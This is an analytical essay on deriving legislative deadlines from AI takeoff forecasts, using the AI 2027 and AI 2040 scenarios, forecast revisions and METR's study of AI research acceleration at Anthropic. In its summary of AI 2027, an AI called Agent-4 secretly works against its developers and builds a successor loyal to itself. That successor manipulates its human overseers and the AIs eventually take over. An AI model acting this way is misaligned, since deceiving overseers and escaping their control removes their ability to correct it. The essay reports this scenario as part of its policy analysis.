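# Working backwards from an AI takeoff date to a deadline for regulation

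## What a regulatory window is

A regulatory window is the time in which a government can adopt a rule and still change how events turn out. In writing about artificial intelligence, those events are usually takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to do all of AI research will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. One can reason backwards from a date like that to a deadline for legislation.

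The reasoning has few steps. Takeoff begins around some date, the takeoff date. Past a certain point, which may fall before that date or after it, no new rule can change the outcome. The latest date on which a rule in force could still reduce the risk is the last useful moment. Some authors call it the point of no return, and Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* carries the idea in its title. Laws are also slow at both ends. Lawmaking time runs from a serious proposal to an enacted law or a signed agreement; implementation time runs from enactment until the rule changes what developers do. Together they make up the lead time. So there is a latest date to enact a rule, and an earlier latest date to start work on it:

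latest enactment date = last useful moment − implementation time

latest starting date = last useful moment − implementation time − lawmaking time

In a hypothetical example, takeoff begins in January 2030 and a rule has to be in force six months earlier, by July 2029, to do any good. If developers need a year to comply, the legislature has to pass the law by July 2028. If passing it takes eighteen months, work on it has to start by January 2027, three years before takeoff. The deadline for starting can therefore pass while takeoff still looks remote.

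This is why much of the writing on the subject is about preparation. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that without advance groundwork "it will be too late" to coordinate, or coordination will have to use much worse mechanisms. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes a plan for slowing automated AI research that its proponents think will be impossible to carry out unless preparation starts now.

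In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applies the whole argument to a real case. Wiblin starts from evidence that full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as summer 2027. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same; it is "full" when AIs do essentially all of the work. Progress might then run at two to twenty times its present speed. Writing in December 2026, Wiblin concludes that rules must be in place within three to six months, or nine at the most. California's government had recently recommended a law that would let the state cap the share of a company's computing power used by AIs doing AI research. By default, though, a law that California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, about four months after even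 the nine-month deadline. Wiblin therefore examines procedures that would bring a law into force sooner.

In August 2026 a sceptical reader of the AI Futures Project's blog did the same subtraction. The reader estimated that an enforceable federal rule would take four to six years, starting from nothing. The vote would come only halfway through, because a new agency would still need money, staff and a rulemaking of its own. The group's forecasts at the time had AI fully automating coding between 2027 and 2030, so the reader concluded that enforcement would arrive years late. Wiblin and this reader use the same form of argument, but with different lead times because they have different legislatures in mind.

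### Three milestones

The start of takeoff is too vague to count back from, so forecasters use milestones. The earliest of the three that matter here is the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For example, someone at a bank could describe a new app feature in the morning and have working, tested software later that day with no programmer involved, though people would still have to decide whether the feature was a good idea.

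That last part, carried over to AI research, separates an AC from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A SAR can do every part of AI research at least as well as the best human researchers, so the research is fully automated. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls the additional ability research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Computing power limits how many experiments can be run, so faster coding helps only up to a point, and after that progress depends on knowing which experiments are worth running. Lifland and colleagues set the SAR threshold at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI alone than have the best human team in the world with no AI.

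Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends this beyond the laboratory, beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For example, it would give better tax advice than the best accountant in the country and better diagnoses than the best physician. The *AI Futures Model* has a more measurable version, in which the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. In the same model, superintelligence goes beyond TED-AI, exceeding the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

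Writers are inconsistent about which milestone marks the start of takeoff. They usually choose the full automation of AI research (SAR). But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts from an earlier milestone, AC, in its example of a takeoff that takes a year and a half to reach TED-AI. A deadline counted back from AC falls earlier than one counted back from SAR.

### Why the clock starts with research

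The count starts from something that happens inside a few companies, even though most people will notice AI through their jobs, because automated AI research feeds back on itself. An AI that automates AI research produces a better AI researcher, which produces a better one again, so human working speed no longer limits the pace. Automating a task like bookkeeping only makes that task cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives AI speeding up AI research as its example of how progress before 2030 could accelerate dramatically. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, identifies the degree of that speed-up as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

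The loop does not necessarily keep accelerating. In the *AI Futures Model*, once research is automated, good ideas become harder to find, which slows progress, while the AIs' research taste improves, which speeds it up. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If it doesn't, progress slows until more computing power is available. The model's simulations range from reaching superintelligence some months after SAR to slowing down in this way. Automating chip design and chip factories would also speed up AI progress, but the AI Futures Project expects longer lead times there than in software.

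A date for general economic automation would also be a poor anchor because it probably comes much later and researchers disagree about it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the fact that systems must be deployed in the economy as well as be capable, but note that wording alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years. A deadline counted back from 2116 would fall decades after the systems in question came into existence.

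Research automation also has a drawback as a starting point, because outsiders can't easily see it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading laboratories say AI generates most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. The laboratories publish no systematic figures on how much of their progress comes from AI-generated ideas.

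### Backcasting

Working back from a future state to present action is called "backcasting", and both the term and the literature on it come from energy policy. John Robinson coined the word in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how to meet them. Robinson credited the approach to Amory Lovins, who had used it in the 1970s to work out "soft energy paths", alternatives to ever-growing conventional energy supply.

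A forecaster works in the opposite direction, extending a town's electricity demand along its present curve to estimate how many power stations the town will need. A backcaster starts from the town living comfortably on half the power in 2050 and asks what building rules it must have by 2030. Geurs and van Wee quote Robinson's statement that backcasting is concerned with how desirable futures can come about, not which futures are likely. The method was designed for long horizons. Robinson's later paper, *Futures under glass* (1990), proposed it for changes over 20 to 100 years. Kishita, Höjer and Quist describe four decades of steady growth in backcasting studies, many of which adapt the 1990 framework.

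The regulatory window argument takes little from Robinson's backcasting except the idea of working backwards from an end point. Robinson starts from a future somebody wants, but the people making the window argument mostly fear takeoff. Robinson's method can also do without predictions, whereas the window argument needs a forecast of the takeoff date. The argument therefore combines that forecast with a backcast of everything before it, over a few years or even months. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, is closer to Robinson's original method. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy find that backcasting is often only weakly linked to present policy-making, a standing complaint that the window argument avoids by giving policymakers a latest starting date.

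### The pacing problem, with an end date

Law lagged behind technology long before anyone worried about takeoff, and scholars call this the pacing problem. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) take the term from Wallach and Marchant, who used it for regulatory systems that have no suitable measures ready by the time a fast-moving technology begins to affect society. Reuel and Undheim partly blame the habit of writing a law and then leaving it unchanged for five or ten years.

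Reuel and Undheim's main example is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but it won approval only in March 2024, with provisions due to take effect between six and 36 months after publication. In the meantime, foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, came into wide use. They did not fit the Act's original scheme, which sorted AI by the risk of its uses. Legislators had to add a clause midway, which they could do only because negotiations were still open. If the models had arrived after enactment, Reuel and Undheim argue, the Act might have been largely ineffective against them. They propose adaptive governance, in which regulators keep revising binding minimum standards as they learn.

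That remedy works only if there is a next time. A town that adopts a building code after an earthquake has acted late, but the code will still protect people in the next one. The window argument adds to the pacing problem a date after which catching up is impossible. Lag does repeated harm before that date, but a law passed after it, however good, cannot change the outcome it was meant to change. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, noting that events may overtake much of the institutional preparation they recommend if the shortest forecasts from laboratory leaders are right.

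Takeoff would also increase how far AI advances during the lag. Suppose a legislature needs eighteen months to respond to a new development. If AI progress speeds up tenfold, a figure in the middle of Wiblin's range, AI would advance as much in those eighteen months as it would in fifteen years at today's rate.

The pacing problem is about slow law, but "pacing" on its own has recently acquired a different meaning, which is about slowing the technology. The AI Futures Project uses it to mean moderating when developers reach a stated level of capability.

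### What goes into the calculation

The first input is the date on which takeoff would begin if nobody passed the kind of rule under discussion. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specifies that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

The last useful moment depends on what the rule is meant to do as well as on when takeoff begins, so it is a separate input. Lawmaking time and implementation time also need separate estimates. In Wiblin's California case, a vote could come quickly and the default effective date causes the delay, while in a divided Congress the vote may be the obstacle.

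The remaining input is a political trigger, the event or shift in opinion that makes enough legislators willing to act. Lawmaking time starts to run only when there is a serious proposal, and a proposal without votes can sit for years. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that overriding a presidential veto would be hard at today's level of concern. He expects more measures to gain majority support in both parties as concern rises. A trigger can also change the other inputs. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, responding to the four-to-six-year estimate, pointed out that federal bills went from draft to signature within days after the September 11 attacks and again during the Covid-19 pandemic.

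## How published scenarios place the moment for regulation

A scenario is a story about the future with dates attached. Its writers have to pick a month for events that an abstract argument can leave vague, such as officials finding out what is going on or losing the chance to act. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published the best-known example, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 as their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, mostly month by month.

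### What the government knows in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain keeps its best systems in-house, so officials depend on what the company chooses to show them. In February 2027 it gives its first big briefing, presenting a system called Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's research on algorithms. A staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. The President chooses one of the milder options, adding security requirements to the company's defence contract, but Chinese spies still steal the model. In March OpenBrain fully automates its coding. By May the President's advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent but disagree about what that implies, so they keep tightening security.

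In AI 2027, nobody asks for regulation until July 2027, when OpenBrain's American competitors see that they are losing and push for immediate rules to slow it down. They are too late because OpenBrain has already won over the President, not because legislation is slow. The executive branch is about the only body that could still stop the company.

In the scenario "AI 2027", AI takes over all AI research in August 2027, and the mood in the White House turns grim. Officials plan for seizing other companies' data centres for OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, for bombing Chinese data centres, and for an emergency shutdown if an AI goes rogue. Diplomats outline an arms control treaty, but most of the government would rather extend the American lead.

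The public finds out in October, only because a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo by OpenBrain's safety researchers, who suspect that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Congress issues subpoenas. One in five Americans now name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government people to manage OpenBrain jointly.

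*AI 2027* splits into two endings at a committee vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the company makes some quick fixes that hide the warning signs. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4, and by November 2027 Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President turns them down because America is winning. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The AIs don't kill anyone until mid-2030, but a new law would achieve nothing during the two and a half years of booming growth and new medicines before then.

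In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories and brings in several dozen outside researchers. Once the researchers catch the copies contradicting one another, the committee shuts the model down, and OpenBrain loses its lead. To win it back, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to move most of five competitors' computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the scenario, the move is legally possible only because the competitors' leaders cooperate and don't sue. Congress contributes only a few payments to displaced workers.

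On these dates, the last useful moment is December 2027, ten months after the February briefing, four months after AI takes over the research and two months after the leak. A law that takes effect a year after it passes would have to pass by December 2026, before the briefing. Powers that somebody can use the same week, such as switching a model off, still work in October.

Even October may be too late. A system as capable as Agent-4 might have swayed the committee's vote, as its successor does a month later in the race ending, and then the last useful moment for regulation would have passed before the committee met. The October date could still hold if Agent-4 is far better at AI research than at persuading people.

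The authors' own uncertainty is wider still. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this level of AI, but their median dates were somewhat later, and they have since revised their forecasts. They also thought it plausible that the progress they describe over 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower. That would shrink the ten months between the first briefing and the last useful moment to two months, or stretch them to just over four years, which is enough time to pass an ordinary law.

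Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote the race ending forwards, choosing what seemed most plausible at each point. For the slowdown ending, they went back to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control, which is closer to backcasting. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a roadmap and disown many of the choices in it.

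### Tracing a policy through the timeline

The AI Futures Project calls one use of timelines like this "scenario scrutiny." An analyst takes a proposed policy, tries to write a plausible, dated story in which the policy makes things better, and looks for the point where the story stops being plausible.

*AI 2027* includes a safeguard whose weakness is easy to miss until it is checked against a particular month. OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as external release. In May 2027 OpenBrain has the most capable system in the world and no near-term plan to release it, so the British government knows nothing about it.

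In AI 2027, the public learns about Agent-4 in October only through a whistleblower. A leak was already less likely by then, because new security clearances in the spring had pushed out some employees who sympathised with AI safety. The authorities feared these employees would become whistleblowers. Congress could find out sooner if the law protected whistleblowers or made companies report on the systems they use internally. In this timeline, either measure would have to be in force by about May 2027 to help much.

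Nick Marsh has used scenario scrutiny to choose early priorities for US policy. The method suits this task because a timeline shows when it becomes too late to adopt each measure. In this scenario, an emergency shutdown system can wait until August and still be useful in October, but better protection for the model can't wait that long, because spies steal it in February. The ranking depends on the scenario, however. If the spies fail, security becomes much less urgent and another measure takes priority.

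### Counting back from 2030

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project applied the method to its own recommendations for governments in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that he and his co-authors want development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

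The plan centres on an agreement between the United States and China, whose governments don't trust each other. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the earlier scenario and parts of this one, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the high power consumption of large data centres, then move them to licensed sites where each country's auditors can check what the other is running. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

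Not much gets done in the years before the agreement. SmarterX, an AI education company, describes an AI Transparency Act of 2027 that changes little, followed by a presidential race that AI dominates.

| Date | Step in Plan A | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A transparency law changes little | The authors' choice |
| 2028 | AI dominates the presidential election | The US electoral calendar |
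| 2029 | The US and China reach an agreement | Superintelligence due in 2030 |
| 2030 | Monitoring of chips and data centres is ready | Superintelligence due in 2030 |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities | The authors' choice |
| Mid-2030s | AI progress pauses at the level of top human geniuses | The capability level, which the authors chose |
| About 2040 | Humans hand some powers to trusted AIs, and superintelligence follows | A rough limit on how long the agreement can last |

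Only the middle of the table follows from the 2030 date. The agreement has to be working by then, and it can't work without monitoring technology that Alexander thinks would take one to two years to get ready. To have the technology ready by January 2030, work on it has to begin between January 2028 and January 2029, which is probably before the next president takes office and before there is any agreement to monitor. The firmest deadline in Plan A is therefore for engineers and their funders, and Alexander has already recommended grants to organisations doing this work.

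The election date is just as fixed, but it has nothing to do with AI. The 2028 presidential election is the last before 2030, and it leaves the winner about a year before then. The same election would come too late to matter if superintelligence were due in 2028, and voters would get another one first if it were due in 2034.

The date does not dictate a deal with China. The scenario also sketches four alternatives, which the company Timewell summarises in its guide to the scenario. Plan B is to sabotage China's AI programme, Plan C is to spend some of the American lead on safety, Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan S is to stop indefinitely. A government facing superintelligence in 2030 will end up with one of these plans or something similar, even if it never chooses one.

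The scenario has a second deadline after 2030, because the slowdown can't last for ever. Arms control agreements tend to decay, and Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Either side might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms will eventually make it possible to train a dangerous AI on a university's hardware, which nobody could monitor. Together these considerations give the two countries a decade or two. How fast the limit rises in that time and where it stops are choices. The last date is flexible. Alexander says superintelligence arrives soon after the 2040 handover "just for narrative flow", and he would let the trusted AIs take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

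### What the exercise leaves untested

Writing out the steps reveals problems. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable, but American regulators want a ban. The President phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. A critic quotes this passage in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) and objects that Plan A gives plenty of detail on how each country could monitor or destroy the other's computing power, but almost none on how they would settle a disagreement without resorting to destruction. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and thought that even muddling through case by case would improve on the status quo.

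That may be true once the agreement exists. But the critic also expects the missing procedure to discourage governments from signing, and there may not be enough time in 2029 to negotiate one. Scrutinizing the scenario was useful because it exposed this problem, though some of the scrutiny came from a hostile reader.

A scenario can identify a missing step that nobody then takes. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. Both countries may well fear uncontrolled AI, but they would still have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the capability limits and who inspects sites with links to the military.

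Alexander writes that America is wise and foresightful in the scenario "by narrative fiat", while its rivals still have to behave believably. The authors therefore consider carefully whether China would sign a treaty, but assume that the United States would. That is a reasonable way to test a treaty's design, but much less useful for estimating how long American politics takes, because the scenario fixes America's behaviour in advance.

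According to a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement, this would require the country's political leaders to share the AI safety community's view by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy is inseparable from competition with China. The reader thinks that most politicians treat AI and China as unrelated subjects, and that superintelligence sounds absurd to a typical presidential candidate. The reader also describes an outcome missing from the scenario, in which a government alarmed enough to sign such a deal might instead take over the AI companies, since that is a simpler promise to make in a campaign.

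This objection concerns the step in the schedule with the least room for delay. If the change of mind comes two years late, it comes in 2030, the year superintelligence was due. The scenario gives reasons why it might come sooner, chiefly a series of alarming AI advances in the late 2020s, but no evidence that alarm would lead politicians to choose this policy over another.

Plan A is meant as a recommendation, and Kokotajlo told Axios that it's good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Alexander adds that governments in a crisis turn to whatever plausible plan is available, so somebody should have one ready. These are good reasons to write the scenario, but they don't help determine whether there is still time to regulate, since even the best available plan can have almost no chance of adoption.

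Readers can also easily overrate a detailed story, because detail tends to make a story feel more believable even though each extra detail can only make the whole less probable. Suppose a plan needs five political steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. Each step looks likely, but the chance of all five is about 17%.

A story about AI also leaves out most other government business. Kokotajlo, recapping the earlier scenario for Lawfare, said AI becomes so important that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI". Real legislators will have to deal with wars and budgets in the same months, so a timeline that omits them will probably make lawmaking look quicker than it is.

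The forecasters' record counts in their favour. In 2021 one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* wrote an earlier scenario that anticipated $100 million training runs, AI models that reason in written steps, and sweeping controls on chip exports. Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting that coding agents would rapidly take over in early 2026. Apart from the export controls, though, these predictions are about technology, and the forecasters could make them by extending trends in computing power and benchmark scores. They have no such trend for predicting a 6–4 committee vote. The nearest substitute is probably the 25 or so tabletop exercises behind the scenario, which show what players do in a game.

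### Domestic rules first

Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps he proposes. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. A president would still make the decision in 2028 or 2029, so the American deadline hardly changes.

Under the original plan, nothing slows down until two rival governments have signed an agreement and begun to carry it out. If domestic rules came first, American companies could start slowing down during the negotiations, and the US government could begin tracking chips on its own territory without anyone's permission.

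Domestic regulation revives an old objection that a country slowing down alone would hand its rival a dangerous advantage. Plan A starts with China because analysts in the story insist on this point. The same worry applies to the committee vote in *AI 2027*, when DeepCent is two months behind. A domestic rule that slowed American companies then would give China about two months to respond before it caught up. A longer lead would allow more time but also give China more reason to use the pause to close the gap. The group's domestic proposals of August 2026 have to deal with this problem.

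### If takeoff never comes

All of these calendars assume that a takeoff is coming. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios that differ on whether one happens. CFG's researchers used morphological analysis, which meant listing the main uncertainties, working out the values each could take, and combining those values into consistent worlds. The results include a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI, a consolidation of corporate power, geopolitical competition and a plateau. CFG doesn't predict which will happen.

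In the takeoff branch, working backwards to a deadline is much the same as in *AI 2027*. The branches about power need a different calculation, because a government worried about a single company or rival controlling advanced AI has to act while it still has leverage over them, and it could lose that leverage before any AI is superhuman.

CFG's plateau branch begins in mid-2025, with models still improving, particularly at reasoning. Then developers start to run out of useful training data. Businesses find that putting AI to work takes a lot of customisation, security checks and staff training, so the benefits arrive slowly. Investors lose patience and stop funding huge new training facilities. The branch leads to two possible endings by 2029. Actual progress through 2026 has looked nothing like this, though a plateau could still start later than CFG imagined.

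If AI progress plateaus, there is no date after which regulation would come too late. Legislators can watch how people use the technology, pass a law and amend it if it works badly, as Reuel and Undheim recommend. If Congress had rushed through a strict limit on AI research to beat a 2030 deadline, companies would be paying to guard against a takeoff that wasn't about to happen. In the takeoff branch, the same limit passed on the same day might be months too late. Legislators have to decide without knowing which branch they are in, so they need estimates of how likely each one is and when takeoff would begin.

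## Turning a forecast date into a deadline

The AI Futures Project is a good source for a forecast date because it has published forecasts since April 2025 and explained each revision. It has moved its dates later once and earlier three times, and a deadline for legislation counted back from them would have moved as often.

### How the forecasts moved

The first dates come from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI passes human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The forecasters' own medians, the dates by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were later than the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo later wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that his median had been 2028 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

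In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model. The new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Some readers thought the forecast had moved from 2027 to 2031, but Kokotajlo told one of them that his own estimate had moved only from 2027 to 2029.

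By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had reversed part of the delay. Kokotajlo's AC median was now mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. Much of the change came from the work of METR, a nonprofit that measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon at 80% succeeds four times in five at tasks that take a skilled programmer four hours. The forecasters had thought that horizons were doubling every five and a half months. After looking at newer models, Kokotajlo shortened this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one.

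In August the group turned to a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's inputs in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* show how it produces a date. He put current uplift at 2, meaning AI was adding 1 to a normal working speed of 1. He thought the added part was doubling every five months and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The added part would need a little over four doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months, until spring 2028. The full model also lets the doublings speed up. The group's forecasts for AC ranged from 2027 to 2030. Brendan Halstead thought even the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%.

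The forecast dates then moved earlier. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's previous median for SAR was about 2030, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

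| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | AC | March 2027 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | SAR | August 2027 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Whole group | AC | 2027 to 2030 |
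| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Whole group | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Whole group | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Comparing forecasts for different milestones can be misleading. Within a year, Kokotajlo went from forecasting late 2029 for an AI that automates coding to forecasting 2027 for one that automates all of the research (SAR). Since SAR is the harder milestone, his view changed by more than the two years between those dates. Lifland's median date for SAR moved by about three years. Any deadline based on forecasts like these should probably carry at least that much uncertainty.

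### What METR found at Anthropic

Lifland and colleagues name METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as the biggest single reason for the November change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wanted to know whether the company was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from going further. METR's list of what the researchers saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of gains in training efficiency, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

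Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one number, the AECI, which is its version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. For the main measurement, METR compared how fast the AECI rose before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years of its earlier progress in one.

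METR judges, based partly on the interviews and the confidential data, that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Unreleased models account for some of the increase. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it documented its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these systems, which finished training between July and October.

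METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI use accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about this number and thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still run the research and mostly use the models as assistants. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because a whole company doesn't speed up by the same factor as its individual staff. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

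The doubling could be an overestimate. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on others, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Future progress could also be faster than the doubling suggests if automating more of the research speeds it up further. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about particular bottlenecks several times as they learned more. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within the METR team.

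Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the cuts. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes his worry that the details would give others "a road map" for going faster.

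METR also compared Anthropic's public August report on the risks of its models with a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL adds that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration under way at the time. A forecaster who relied on that version in August would have used too low a figure.

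One sceptic of rapid takeoff wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, and Mother Jones points out that METR's access still depends on company policy. The most important gap is in the evidence for why Anthropic sped up, which is much weaker than the evidence that it did. If AI is causing the speed-up, better AI should increase it, and takeoff may be close. If Anthropic sped up by hiring well or by adopting methods that worked elsewhere, progress could level off at the new rate or drop back.

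### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues turned the speed METR measured into a date. They started with AI's share of the speed-up, which is four-fifths of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. AI alone would therefore make progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That is a bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power, which AI assistants don't increase. A 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one.

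They then extrapolated in several ways. The simplest assumes research taste keeps rising at its recent rate, which gives SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they handle uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do gives late 2027, and extending staff's self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate, and half of those reached SAR by February 2027. That date becomes later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

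The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from a model that had just missed a large change. Lifland and colleagues investigated why but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods agree to within about a year, but they rely so heavily on Anthropic's data that an error in that data would shift several of their estimates in the same direction.

Other people who read the same evidence reached different dates. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months. Mother Jones describes fears on the shortest timescales as unusual even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the worst risks to be a few years away. OpenAI aims to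 build an AI researcher by March 2028.

### Reasons to expect a later date

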